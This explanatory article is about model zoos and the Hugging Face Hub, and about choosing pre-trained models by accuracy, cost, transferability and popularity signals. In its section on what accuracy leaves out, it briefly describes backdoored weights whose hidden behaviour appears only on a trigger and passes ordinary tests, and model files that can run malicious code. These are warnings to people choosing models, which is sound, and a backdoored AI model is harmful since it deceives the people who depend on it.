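# Model zoos and the Hugging Face Hub: choosing and reusing pre-trained models

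## What a model zoo is and what choosing from one involves

A model zoo is a collection of trained machine-learning models that other people can download and reuse. Most are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers a network multiplies by are its weights, which a computer sets automatically during training. It runs the network on one example after another, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Small networks have a few million weights, and the largest openly released ones have a trillion or more.

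A pre-trained model is one that its developers have already trained on a large dataset and released for others to use or adapt. The download consists of one or more files of weights and a description of the network's layout, called its architecture, which is needed to interpret the weights.

Sharing weights through a zoo makes economic sense because training a model is expensive and copying its weights is nearly free. In *Introducing TensorFlow Hub*, Gordon (2018) gave the example of NASNet, an image classifier that took thousands of hours to train on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of this arithmetic). He pointed out that sharing the weights also shares the computing time and the dataset used to produce them.

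Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on data for a narrower task. It can cost far less than training a model from scratch. Hugging Face, a company that develops open machine-learning software, trained a fairly small language model, with 3 billion weights, on 384 high-end GPUs for 24 days, according to its *SmolLM3*. That is about 221,000 GPU-hours, or some $440,000 at an assumed two dollars an hour. For fine-tuning a model of one to three billion weights, Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) gives a price of $5 to $15, for a few hours on a much cheaper chip.

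Those prices leave out people's time, which can be the larger part of the cost. In *Reusing Deep Learning Models*, Davis, Jajal and colleagues (2024) report from interviews that skilled engineers sometimes needed months to find a good model and bring it to acceptable performance. Davis and colleagues also knew of no study that directly compared the engineering cost of reuse with that of building from scratch. Reuse clearly saves computing, but any saving in labour depends a good deal on how hard it is to choose a model.

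Even people who train models for a living recommend looking for an existing one first. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) suggests spending a few days building on a strong open model, and training a new one only if prompting, tools and further training of the existing model all fall short. It makes exceptions for projects with very specialised vocabulary, unusual hardware, or a regulator who wants to know exactly what went into the model.

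### Three ways to reuse a model

The simplest way to reuse a model is to run it as it is. This works when the model can already do the target task, meaning the task the person choosing a model wants it to do. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes how Plotly, a maker of data dashboards, wanted to summarise documents automatically and used a ready-made summarising model from Hugging Face's site without training anything. Large language models can be reused this way for more tasks, because a user can describe a new task in the prompt.

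The second way is to fine-tune. Suppose a firm wants to sort photographs of its products into twelve kinds of defect and has a few hundred labelled pictures. It takes a model trained on millions of general photographs and replaces the last layer, which produced the old labels, with a new one that has twelve outputs. It then trains the model on its own pictures. It can adjust only the new layer, so that the rest of the network serves as a fixed detector of edges, textures and shapes, or it can adjust all the weights slightly. Either way it needs far fewer examples than training from scratch would, because the weights already contain most of what the network has to learn about images.

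The third way is conversion, in which the developer changes the model's format so that it runs on other hardware or in other software. Developers often convert models through ONNX, an open file format that many tools can read. Wolf and colleagues measured a speed-up of nearly four times on one model after exporting it to ONNX, and they also offer a way to convert models to Apple's Core ML format for iPhones. Conversion often comes with quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Converters sometimes crash on an operation they do not support, and sometimes, as Davis and colleagues note, they produce a model that runs without errors but gives different outputs from the original. The second failure is worse because nobody notices it without comparing the two models.

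A model made by fine-tuning or converting another model is called a derivative, and the original is its base model. Merging several models also produces a derivative.

Davis and colleagues use slightly different categories. They group running and converting a model together as "deployment", treat fine-tuning as a form of "adaptation", and add "conceptual" reuse, in which engineers rebuild a published design without using its weights. Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, applied these categories to 1,833 natural-science papers that reused a pre-trained model. About 70% adapted the model, 17% deployed it, and fewer than 3% rebuilt it. A language model sorted the papers, and the team checked only 20 of its answers by hand while tuning the prompts, so the exact shares are not very reliable. The gap between adaptation and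 the rest is still probably too wide to be an artefact. For most of these scientists, at least, the accuracy that mattered was the model's accuracy after more training.

### From the Caffe Model Zoo to the Hugging Face Hub

The Caffe Model Zoo was an early collection to use the name. It came from the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center (BVLC), the computer-vision lab at the University of California, Berkeley, that developed the Caffe neural-network toolkit. BVLC's *Caffe Model Zoo* (2014) set out a standard package for a trained model, with scripts for sharing and downloading it. The lab included four of its own models, all for recognising or locating objects in photographs, and named the person who trained each.

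Licensing was complicated from the first weeks. *Caffe* (2014), a paper by the toolkit's developers dated August of that year, described the reference models as being for academic and non-commercial use. The zoo's page, begun in September, released the lab's models for unrestricted use, but the lab, which later became BAIR (Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research), warned that the training photographs might be under copyright. The researchers believed they could release the weights freely because the weights contain none of the original images, but the university did not promise that a court would agree.

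Google's TensorFlow Hub followed in March 2018. A developer put a web address into a line of code, and the program fetched a fixed version of part of a trained network for use in a new one. PyTorch Hub, for Facebook's rival toolkit, came in June 2019. Its contributors kept the models in their own repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and added a small file that listed what users could load.

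Hugging Face started in 2016 with a chatbot for teenagers. It turned to software for transformers, the network design behind most current language models, and then to a site for sharing them. In *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025), the company recalls that researchers left trained models on their own machines or shared them through Google Drive links that broke. This led to the Hugging Face Hub, or the Hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. Wolf and colleagues counted 2,097 user models on it in 2020. In early 2021, Hugging Face opened it to models of every kind.

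Each model on the Hub has a repository, a page with a folder of files and a history of versions, so a user can go back to earlier weights if newer ones behave differently. A repository can include a model card, a document in which the uploader describes the model's use, training data, test results and limits.

Older zoos have since closed or moved. TensorFlow redirected its hub's links to Kaggle Models, another Google site, in November 2023. Intel has deprecated the Open Model Zoo, a collection of over 200 models for its OpenVINO toolkit, and OpenVINO's *Model Zoo* page now sends readers to Hugging Face. By October 2025 the Hub held more than two million public models, roughly a thousand times the 2020 count. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia said the Hub would stay open and users would not need Nvidia hardware.

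### Who does the checking

A zoo can be curated by maintainers who decide what goes in, or open to all uploaders. PyTorch Hub was curated. Contributors had to send the maintainers a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if they accept it. PyTorch (2019) warned that the maintainers would reject some low-quality models and ask for a replacement for any trained on private data. The ONNX project's zoo included sample inputs and the correct outputs for each model, so users could check that their copy ran properly on their own machine. On the Hugging Face Hub, by contrast, anyone with an account can publish a model.

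The Caffe Model Zoo combined a curated set of four models from the lab with a wiki page that any user could edit, where each author set the terms for their own models. Curation takes staff time for every model, which keeps curated zoos small. An open hub is more likely to have a model for an obscure language or an unusual kind of sensor, but users have to do the checking that a curated zoo's staff would do.

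Some checks on a downloaded model can be automated. Caffe's download script compared a file's checksum, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one on record to confirm that the file had arrived intact. A digital signature also shows who posted the file. Neither shows that the model was trained on the data its documentation describes, and Davis and colleagues know of no way to confirm that with high confidence.

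### The choice, stated formally

Write M for the pool of available models. For each model m in the pool, let A(m) be its accuracy on the target task, C(m) its cost, and B the budget. The problem is then:

m* = the model m in M with the highest A(m), subject to C(m) ≤ B

If the developer plans to fine-tune the model, A(m) is its accuracy after fine-tuning. "Accuracy" can mean any measure of quality that suits the task, such as the share of summaries that readers accept.

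Cost has several parts, and a project usually has a separate limit for each:

- Memory. A model with 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 6 gigabytes before it has processed anything, and at 4 bits it takes 1.5.
- Latency, the wait between a request and the answer. It depends on the hardware and the file format as well as on the model, which is why conversion alone can make a model affordable.
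- Price per request, whether the developer pays a provider or rents the machines.
- Fine-tuning time. The developer pays it once, so a $15 training run hardly matters over a million requests.

If the choice depends only on accuracy and one measure of resource use, such as inference time, there is always a best choice among the models that no other model in the pool beats on both.

C(m) is easier to measure than A(m), because a developer can compute memory use from the number of weights and time a few requests without any labelled data. A(m) is the share of correct answers over all the inputs the model will receive in use, most of which do not exist yet. The only way to estimate it is to collect examples of the target task, with the right answers, and run the model on them.

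If a model's true accuracy is A, the accuracy measured on n randomly drawn examples has a standard error, or typical error, of √(A(1−A)/n). For a model that is right 90% of the time, that is 1.3 percentage points with 500 examples, and getting it down to half a point takes 3,600. A one-point lead between two candidates tested on 500 examples is therefore very weak evidence that one is better, although testing both on the same examples helps. The top scorer among hundreds of candidates has probably been lucky as well as good, so its accuracy in use will tend to be lower than its test score.

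To know A(m) for a hundred candidates, the developer has to fine-tune a hundred models. At $5 to $15 each, the computing is affordable for small models, but the cost grows quickly with model size and the number of settings worth trying. Methods that rank the candidates beforehand are therefore appealing.

The usual substitute is a score, P(m), that someone has already published for another task. It helps only to the extent that models that do well on P also do well on A, which is not guaranteed. The ONNX zoo lists image classifiers with their top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right label is not among the model's five best guesses. For sorting photographs into 1,000 everyday categories, ResNet's error is about 3.6% and SqueezeNet's is about 20%. The firm with twelve kinds of defect can reasonably expect ResNet to do better on its task too, but it doesn't know by how much, and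 SqueezeNet might be good enough at a fraction of the size.

A published score also doesn't always belong to the file on offer. The ONNX project took its error rates from the papers that introduced the models, and its 3.6% for ResNet matches what ResNet's inventors reported in 2015 for an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. A single downloaded ResNet will do somewhat worse. Davis and colleagues cite a study of popular models that found significant differences in accuracy and speed between versions of the same model on different hubs. P(m) can therefore be inaccurate even for its stated task.

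### What accuracy leaves out

A model can have the highest A(m), fit the budget and still be the wrong one to use. Its licence may not permit the developer's intended use, as with the first terms for Caffe's reference models. It may produce dangerous instructions or biased judgements that the accuracy test would not reveal. The files may be malicious, since some model formats can contain code that runs on the user's machine; Gordon advised in 2018 taking modules only from a trusted source. The weights may also contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On a test set without the trigger, the model would get the same score as a clean one.

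## The timm library: image models measured for accuracy and cost

PyTorch Image Models, usually called timm, is a curated library of neural networks for images that the engineer Ross Wightman began in 2019. It provides trained weights, the code to run them, and tables of each model's accuracy and cost, measured under the same test conditions. Users can therefore look up A(m) and C(m) before downloading a model, but only for the task of sorting photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures from the web, into 1,000 categories. Few timm users want to do that, so the usefulness of the accuracy figures depends largely on how well ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on other tasks.

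### What the library holds and who decides

The README of PyTorch Image Models (timm) 1.0.31, released in November 2026, lists about a hundred families of network. They range from VGG, which dates from 2014, to the image-reading parts of recent language models such as Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4. The number of usable models is much larger, because a family comes in several sizes and each size can come with several sets of weights. For an experiment that required many image models, *Pandora's Regret* (2026) selected only the timm models that take 224 × 224 pixel images and have at most 50 million weights. This left 601 models, four of which produced invalid numbers when run.

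In a timm model name such as "resnet50.a1_in1k", the part before the dot gives the architecture and the part after it gives the training recipe and data. timm has 18 sets of weights for the plain ResNet-50 architecture alone. At 224 pixels they all run at the same speed, but their ImageNet accuracy ranges from 76.1% to 81.2%, so the choice of weights matters as well as the choice of architecture.

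Wightman decides what goes into timm. The README describes it as his own set of models, which he maintains because other people's collections lacked features he uses. Outsiders propose many of the additions, and he thanks them by name in the release notes. He worked for Hugging Face until early 2026 and has kept publishing new versions since.

Apart from the tables, the main benefit of having one maintainer is that all the models can be used in the same way. The same few lines of code load any of them, replace the last layer, and adapt a colour model to greyscale pictures. The firm with twelve kinds of defect can try another model by changing one name in its script.

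Errors still get into timm despite its curation. Wightman's October 2026 notes include a fix for GCViT, a network whose code had mixed information between the images in a batch, so its output for one image could depend on the others. In August he merged fixes for many small bugs that AI agents had found.

### One test for every model

timm's own account of its tests, *Validation and Benchmark Results*, starts with the 50,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set. The main figure is top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first guess matches the label. Wightman warns that this is not a true test set, since developers look at the same 50,000 pictures while training, to decide which version of a model to keep. The scores are therefore a little flattering. (Public rankings of language models have a worse form of this problem.)

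He also runs the models on five other sets:

- ReaL, the same pictures with corrected labels.
- ImageNetV2, 10,000 new pictures that its makers gathered about ten years later by the original method.
- Sketch, 50,000 drawings and other non-photographic pictures of the same categories.
- Rendition, 30,000 artistic versions of 200 of the categories.
- Adversarial, 7,500 natural photographs that confuse typical classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets none of them right.

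For each model, timm lists the number of weights, the number of operations needed to process one picture, and the measured speed in pictures per second. Operations are usually counted in GMACs, or billions of multiply-accumulates, each of which is one multiplication and one addition. Some papers count those as two operations, so figures from different sources can differ by a factor of two for the same model. In January 2026 Wightman added speeds for every model on three Nvidia graphics cards. A leaderboard on Hugging Face's site combines the speed and accuracy files, and lets users plot any accuracy measure against any measure of size, computation or speed on two graphics cards and two ordinary processors. By default, it ranks models by average accuracy over all the sets except Adversarial.

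### The cost–accuracy front

A model m′ dominates a model m if it is at least as accurate, A(m′) ≥ A(m), and its cost is no higher, C(m′) ≤ C(m), with at least one of these inequalities strict. The cost–accuracy front, or Pareto front, is the set of models that no other model in the pool dominates. Someone choosing a model only on accuracy and that one measure of cost can ignore models outside the front.

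The six rows below come from the comparison table in timm's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k*. The last two columns are calculated from that table's figures. Time per picture is one second divided by the number of pictures per second.

| Model | Picture size (pixels) | Top-1 accuracy | Weights (millions) | GMACs | Pictures per second | Time per picture | On the front for time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
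| resnet18.a1_in1k | 224 | 71.49% | 11.7 | 1.8 | 10,187 | 0.10 ms | Yes |
| resnet50.a1_in1k | 224 | 80.38% | 25.6 | 4.1 | 3,461 | 0.29 ms | Yes |
| gcresnext50ts.ch_in1k | 256 | 80.57% | 15.7 | 3.8 | 2,710 | 0.37 ms | Yes |
| resnetaa101d.sw_in12k_ft_in1k | 224 | 83.54% | 44.6 | 9.1 | 1,864 | 0.54 ms | Yes |
| resnet152.a1h_in1k | 224 | 82.80% | 60.2 | 11.6 | 1,486 | 0.67 ms | No, resnetaa101d dominates it |
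| resnet50_gn.a1h_in1k | 224 | 80.06% | 25.6 | 4.1 | 1,109 | 0.90 ms | No, resnet50 dominates it |

If the firm can spend 0.6 milliseconds on each photograph, four models are fast enough, and the most accurate is resnetaa101d, at 83.54%. If the limit drops to 0.5 milliseconds, the most accurate is gcresnext50ts, three points lower. It leads the plain ResNet-50 by only 0.19 points, and the standard error of a score near 80% on 50,000 pictures is 0.18 points, so the firm might as well take the ResNet-50, which is faster.

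The front also depends on which models are compared. In timm's full table, resnetaa50d gets 81.74% accuracy at 2,813 images a second. It dominates gcresnext50ts and would be the better choice under the half-millisecond limit.

These times are averages over large batches, so they are a poor guide to how long one user waits for one answer. In *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021), Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues describe a machine that finishes 100 examples together in one second, which gives it a throughput of 100 per second and a latency of one second. timm's model card for *convnext tiny.fb in1k* lists a very large ConvNeXt V2 network that handles 28.58 pictures a second in batches of 48. That averages 35 milliseconds per picture, but each batch takes about 1.7 seconds. A developer with a limit on waiting time has to measure the model with the batch size the product will use.

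### Why the cost measures disagree

Ranking the models in the table above by weights or by operations gives a different front. The gcresnext50ts network has fewer weights than the ResNet-50, needs fewer operations and is slightly more accurate, but the ResNet-50 processes 28% more pictures per second. The two ResNet-50 variants have the same number of weights and operations, yet one runs at a third of the speed of the other. When rescaling numbers between layers, the slow variant computes new averages for each picture, while the fast one uses averages stored during training. This probably explains most of the difference in speed.

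Dehghani and colleagues explain why such disagreements are common. The number of weights determines how much memory the model's file takes up, but a network can use the same weight many times. Image transformers do this on a large scale. They cut a picture into square patches and apply the same weights to each one. With patches of 8 × 8 pixels, a 224-pixel picture gives 28 × 28 = 784 patches, plus one extra input that the network uses to form its answer. With patches of 32 × 32 there are only 49, plus the extra one. Dehghani and colleagues measured both versions of one such transformer, ViT-Base:

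| Patch size | Inputs per picture | Weights (millions) | Operations (billions) | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 785 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 ms |
| 32 × 32 | 50 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 ms |

The version with slightly more weights is 18 times as fast.

Operation counts follow speed more closely, but they leave out the time a chip spends fetching numbers from memory and whether it can do the operations in parallel. Each layer must finish before the next starts, so a network with fewer, wider layers can do more of its operations in parallel than a 48-layer network with about as many operations. Dehghani and colleagues found that a wide model of this kind was not necessarily slower than a 48-layer one, though it was less accurate for its operation count. They also cite a technique that cuts a network's operations by 75% but can still make it slower on a graphics card, because the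 card's software does one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones.

Measured speed is what the user cares about, but it holds only for one chip, one version of the software and one implementation of the model. Using timm on an Nvidia V100 card, Dehghani and colleagues compared EfficientNets, which were designed to use few operations, with Swin Transformers. EfficientNets were on the front for accuracy against number of weights and against number of operations, but Swin Transformers did best for accuracy against running time.

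Within a single model family, most measures of resource use rise and fall together, so a user choosing between a small and a large ResNet can usually rely on any of them. When comparing families, it is safer to draw a separate Pareto front for each scarce resource. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) does this, and treats each combination of architecture and weights as a single unit.

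### Does the ImageNet ranking hold for other tasks?

For years the best evidence suggested that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on other datasets. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested 16 networks on 12 other image-classification datasets, both as fixed feature extractors and with full fine-tuning. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 with fixed features and 0.96 with fine-tuning, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

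The same paper found that several common training tricks raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the fixed features much worse for other tasks. timm has 18 versions of ResNet-50, and the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy may owe its rank to such tricks. The paper also found that on two small datasets whose categories closely resemble one another, starting from ImageNet weights gave hardly any benefit over training from scratch.

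In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt repeated the test on six datasets collected for practical problems, such as identifying animals in photos from automatic cameras or classifying satellite images. Their models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 57% to 83%, but on several of the datasets the more accurate models did not consistently do better. On some tasks, artificially varying the training images helped when a better architecture did not.

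*Battle of the Backbones* (2023), by Goldblum and colleagues, widened the comparison beyond classification. A backbone is the pre-trained part of a network, to which developers add new layers for their own task. The study tested many public backbones, with untrained ones as a baseline, on natural, medical and satellite pictures, on locating and outlining objects, on image search, and on pictures unlike the training data. Convolutional networks, an older design than transformers, came first on most tasks if their developers had trained them with labels on large datasets. This was surprising because many researchers were moving to transformers, but many newer backbones have appeared in the three years since.

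Later work has mostly narrowed the conditions under which the ImageNet ranking can be trusted. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) studied models trained on images without labels. Their ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on ReaL and ImageNetV2, but only at about 0.6 with accuracy on Rendition, Sketch and Adversarial. These are the five extra sets in timm's files, so a timm user can see part of the problem without running any models.

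The strongest recent evidence against relying on ImageNet comes from ecology. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 models on nine tasks with 3.1 million images, including camera-trap photographs, drone video and microscope slides. The study kept every network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the models' ecology scores. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and ecology score, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.55 across all the models and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens estimates that, in a pair of these stronger models, the one with the better ImageNet score is worse at ecology about 30% of the time.

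That estimate is rough. His formula, ½(1 − ρ), is exact for a different measure of rank agreement, which usually comes out lower than the one he used, so the true share of wrong orderings is probably somewhat higher. However, part of the fall from 0.55 to 0.42 would be expected with any narrower range of models, and the 95% interval around 0.42 runs from 0.15 to 0.65. BioCLIP, a model trained on pictures of living things, gets 58.5% on ImageNet and 40.6 on the fungi task, while SigLIP 2, a general model, gets 88.9% and 39.0. But SigLIP 2 leads on ImageNet and also has the best average over the nine tasks, so it would have been a decent choice for a biologist with no particular organism in mind.

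For the firm with the defects, the most relevant comparison is *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026), which tests two sets of weights for the same architecture, ConvNeXt. One set was trained on ImageNet labels. The other was distilled from Meta's DINOv3, meaning that the smaller ConvNeXt network learned to imitate this larger one, which had learned from web pictures without labels. After full fine-tuning, the DINOv3 weights did better on every task with colour photographs, and the ImageNet weights did better on X-rays. The study used a single random seed, so small gaps between the two may be chance.

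*A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026) found that ImageNet accuracy was still generally a good guide across eight tasks, although the correlation was weak or even negative on some. The choice of model mattered a lot for textures but hardly at all for satellite images. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) found that the image encoder that worked best in a small robot-control model was not reliably the best in a larger one with the same training and tests, so a ranking can fail to carry over even when the task stays the same.

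These results conflict less than they seem to. The evidence in ImageNet's favour, collected in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), comes largely from datasets of everyday objects, where rankings stay stable even when every model's score drops. ImageNet rankings fail to carry over mostly when the images look different, such as X-rays and sketches, or when the models being compared were trained in very different ways. Kornblith and colleagues compared 16 classification networks, while timm users now choose among models trained on labels, on captions, or without any annotation.

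### What timm's tables leave out

If the firm plans to send doubtful photographs to a human inspector, it needs a model with good calibration as well as accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared image classifiers on calibration, robustness and other properties, and found that the links between them change with the type of network and its training data. Among convolutional networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, models that performed better on unfamiliar pictures also had much better calibration, but there was almost no such link among those trained on ImageNet-1k. A user therefore can't infer calibration from other properties and has to test it separately.

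The licence can also rule out a model on the front. In timm's full table, no other model beats resnext50_32x4d.fb_swsl_ig1b_ft_in1k on both accuracy and speed (82.17% at 2,943 pictures a second), but Facebook released its weights for non-commercial use only. Wightman is also more cautious than the Berkeley lab was about weights trained on ImageNet in general. ImageNet's makers released the pictures for non-commercial research, and he advises users to assume that the same terms apply to weights he trained on them, and to get legal advice before using any in a commercial product.

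The largest gap in timm's results is accuracy on the target task. *Vision Backbone Efficient Selection for Image Classification in Low-Data Regimes* (2024) argues for choosing a backbone separately for each dataset, especially when labelled pictures are scarce, since a model then has little chance to correct poor features during fine-tuning. The paper tests ways to search a large pool without trying every model. Other methods, such as LEEP and LogME, score the candidates before any fine-tuning. Without either approach, the firm could still use timm's speeds to discard everything too slow, then fine-tune half a dozen of the remaining models, with different kinds of training, on its own photographs. It should include at least one model trained on pictures like its own, if there is one, even if that model is well behind the front on ImageNet.

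## The Hugging Face Hub: three million models and the signals for sorting them

The Hugging Face Hub has thousands of times as many models as timm, but nobody tests them all under the same conditions. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 on 28 October 2026. Users can narrow the list using uploaders' descriptions and each model's download and like counts, but none of these measures A(m), accuracy on the target task.

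### What a user can search by

A model's address on the Hub consists of an account name and a model name, such as Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B. Each change to a repository's files creates a new version with its own identifier. A program that loads a model by name alone gets the newest version, so its behaviour can change even if its code doesn't. Developers can prevent this by putting the identifier of the version they tested in the code.

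The model card is a text file that starts with a header of labelled fields for software to read, followed by free text for human readers. The fields include the task, the licence, the training datasets, the base model and the library needed to run the model. The Hub turns these fields into tags, which its search filters use. Uploaders fill in the header themselves, and the Hub doesn't verify the stated licence or training data.

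Users can filter models by task, licence, library, size and other attributes, and a "Base only" switch hides derivatives. They can sort the results by downloads, likes or "trending", the default, which favours models currently attracting attention. Each entry shows the model's task, number of weights, date of last update, downloads over the past 30 days and total likes.

Filters work only on fields that are filled in. Of the top 30 models on the trending list on 28 October, four were missing a task, a size or both. One was LTX-2.5, a video generator with 2.23 million downloads. It had no size listed, so someone filtering by size would probably never see it.

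Filtering by tag can also hide suitable models even when the tags are correct. The firm with twelve kinds of defect would naturally filter for "image classification", but Meta tags its DINOv3 models as "image feature extraction" because they come without a final layer that outputs labels. The firm intends to replace that layer anyway, so the filter would hide some of its best candidates for colour photographs.

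Browsing without filters is not much use because the trending list stops at page 100. At 30 models per page, it covers 3,000 models, or about 0.1% of the total.

### How few of the models anyone uses

Hugging Face published reports on the Hub in spring, summer and fall 2026. The number of public models grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or by about 2,500 a day, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese financial news site's account of the summer report.

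*State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, the fall report by Reynolds (2026), came out on 30 November. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, lists more than 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, which are small web applications that often demonstrate a model. Users created about 2 million repositories across all three types in the first ten months of 2026. In September, roughly one new repository in seven came from software that identified itself as an AI agent.

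Most of these models are rarely downloaded. The summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. With 2.96 million models, that 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories.

Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at about half, and said the 200 most downloaded models had 49.6% of all downloads. Growth can't explain the jump from half to 85.6%. The spring figure covered about two million models, so about one million had fewer than 200 downloads. Even if none of the million or so models added since then had reached 200, the share in summer would have been only about two thirds. The two reports must have counted differently, and the exact share depends on the counting method. Both show that a tiny fraction of the models gets nearly all the use.

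Many uploads were probably never meant for other people. Hugging Face's training software can publish a model automatically at the end of a run, so a student who tries ten settings may create ten repositories. But a low download count doesn't prove that a model is bad. According to Hugging Face's spring report, communities built around one language or subject often keep using a model with modest total downloads. For someone who needs to transcribe a language with few speakers, a model with 150 downloads may be the only candidate.

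Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) assembled a weekly history of downloads from 2020 to 2025. In their data, the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. The median, the middle value when all downloads are sorted by size, rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few very large models can produce that gap. If 97 downloads out of 100 are of a model with 400 million weights and three are of one with 680 billion, the mean is about 20.8 billion and the median is still 400 million.

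Small models lead in downloads partly because developers release far more of them. The spring report cites a comparison of the ten most popular models in each size class by the ATOM Project, which tracks the use of open models. Among these, the median model with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times the downloads of the median model above 100 billion.

### What a download count measures

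According to Hugging Face's documentation, because a repository can contain dozens of files, the Hub measures downloads of most models by counting requests for one small file that a program needs to load the model, usually the configuration file. It counts every request, including those that only check whether the file has changed. The standard loading software makes such a check whenever it opens a model already on the user's disk, so the count can rise without any weights being transferred.

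The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 benefits from this more than most. It turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, so a program can find sentences with similar meanings by comparing the lists. It has about 23 million weights and runs easily on a laptop. The quick-start example for its library, Sentence Transformers, loads this model, and developers have copied that example into search tools, tutorials and test suites.

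Test suites can inflate download counts because software teams run them automatically after every change to their code, often on a fresh machine that has to download the model again. A team that does this 100 times each working day adds about 2,000 downloads a month, even if nobody on the team has compared all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with any other model. By comparison, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Hugging Face acknowledges in its spring report that automated systems inflate the counts of small models, but maintains that the trend towards smaller models is real.

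A high download count still has some value. If a great many programs load a model every day, its files almost certainly work, common software supports it, and other users have probably already found and written about its worst bugs. These are good reasons to consider a popular model, particularly for a developer with little time, but popularity is very weak evidence that the model is more accurate than a less popular one on photographs of product defects.

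### Likes and downloads pick out different models

A like is a click on a model's heart icon by a logged-in user. By Hugging Face's count in 2026, only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. The download count shown covers the past 30 days, while likes add up over a model's whole life. In addition, programs download models, while likes come only from people, who tend to give them when a model is in the news.

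Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, collected more than 13,000 likes in the month after its release in August 2026, about two thirds of the nearly 19,000 it had after just under three months. The spring report cites research by Choksi and colleagues, which found that interest in an open model generally peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A like count therefore largely reflects excitement at launch.

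Three models on the trending list of 28 October appear both in their original form and as a plain compressed copy. All three copies are in GGUF, a file format for running quantised models on ordinary computers.

| Model | Downloads of the original | Likes of the original | Downloads of the GGUF copy | Likes of the GGUF copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 117,000 | 3,470 | 1,380,000 | 415 |
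| flint | 14,000 | 1,110 | 178,000 | 303 |
| Spark-X2.6-4B | 8,220 | 828 | 147,000 | 210 |

The copies had 12 to 18 times as many downloads as the originals and roughly a quarter of the likes or fewer. People apparently run the version that fits on their machine and credit the original developer. Some of the difference in downloads arises because the Hub counts every GGUF file separately, so someone who copies a whole repository containing ten levels of compression adds ten downloads. Neither downloads nor likes are a good guide to whether an original or its copy is better.

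### What goes with popularity

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, asked what distinguishes popular models from the rest. They collected the details of all 2,669,500 public models on the Hub on 28 February 2026 and then removed most of them:

- Models less than about six months old, which hadn't had time to build up stable counts. This left 1,935,844.
- Repositories smaller than 300 MiB (about 315 megabytes), many of which contained no model files. This left 967,002.
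- Models with fewer than two likes. This left 66,909.

The last step is informative in itself, since 93% of the models that remained at that point had one like or none.

Among the 66,909 remaining models, the rank correlation between downloads and likes was 0.36, so either ranking accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other. Wu and colleagues therefore analysed the two separately. For each, they compared the top 10% of models with the bottom 80%, leaving out those in between to make the contrast clearer.

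They recorded 31 features of each repository, such as the length of the model card, the number of files and whether the weights were quantised. Most of the features with at least a small effect concerned documentation. Popular models had longer cards, more code examples, and more links to GitHub and research papers. Quantisation was associated differently with downloads than with likes, which fits the pattern in the table above.

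Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell popular models from unpopular ones using these features alone, without running the models. The best reached an AUC of 0.861 for downloads and 0.848 for likes. This means it scored a randomly chosen popular model above a randomly chosen unpopular one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study did not measure the models' accuracy, so it does not show that a long model card is a sign of a good model. Its aim was to help uploaders make their models more visible. Following its advice means writing a longer card and adding some code examples, which does not change the model's weights.

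The direction of cause is also unclear. A clear card may attract users, but a developer whose model becomes popular also has more reason to improve the card and more questions to answer in it. Or both could result from the uploader being a large company with a reputation and staff to write documentation. The paper's results give some support to this last explanation. When the classifier was trained on one group of models and tested on another, its AUC fell by 0.12 to 0.17 on average, and it did especially badly when the groups came from different kinds of contributor. Part of what it had learned was apparently specific to who had uploaded the model.

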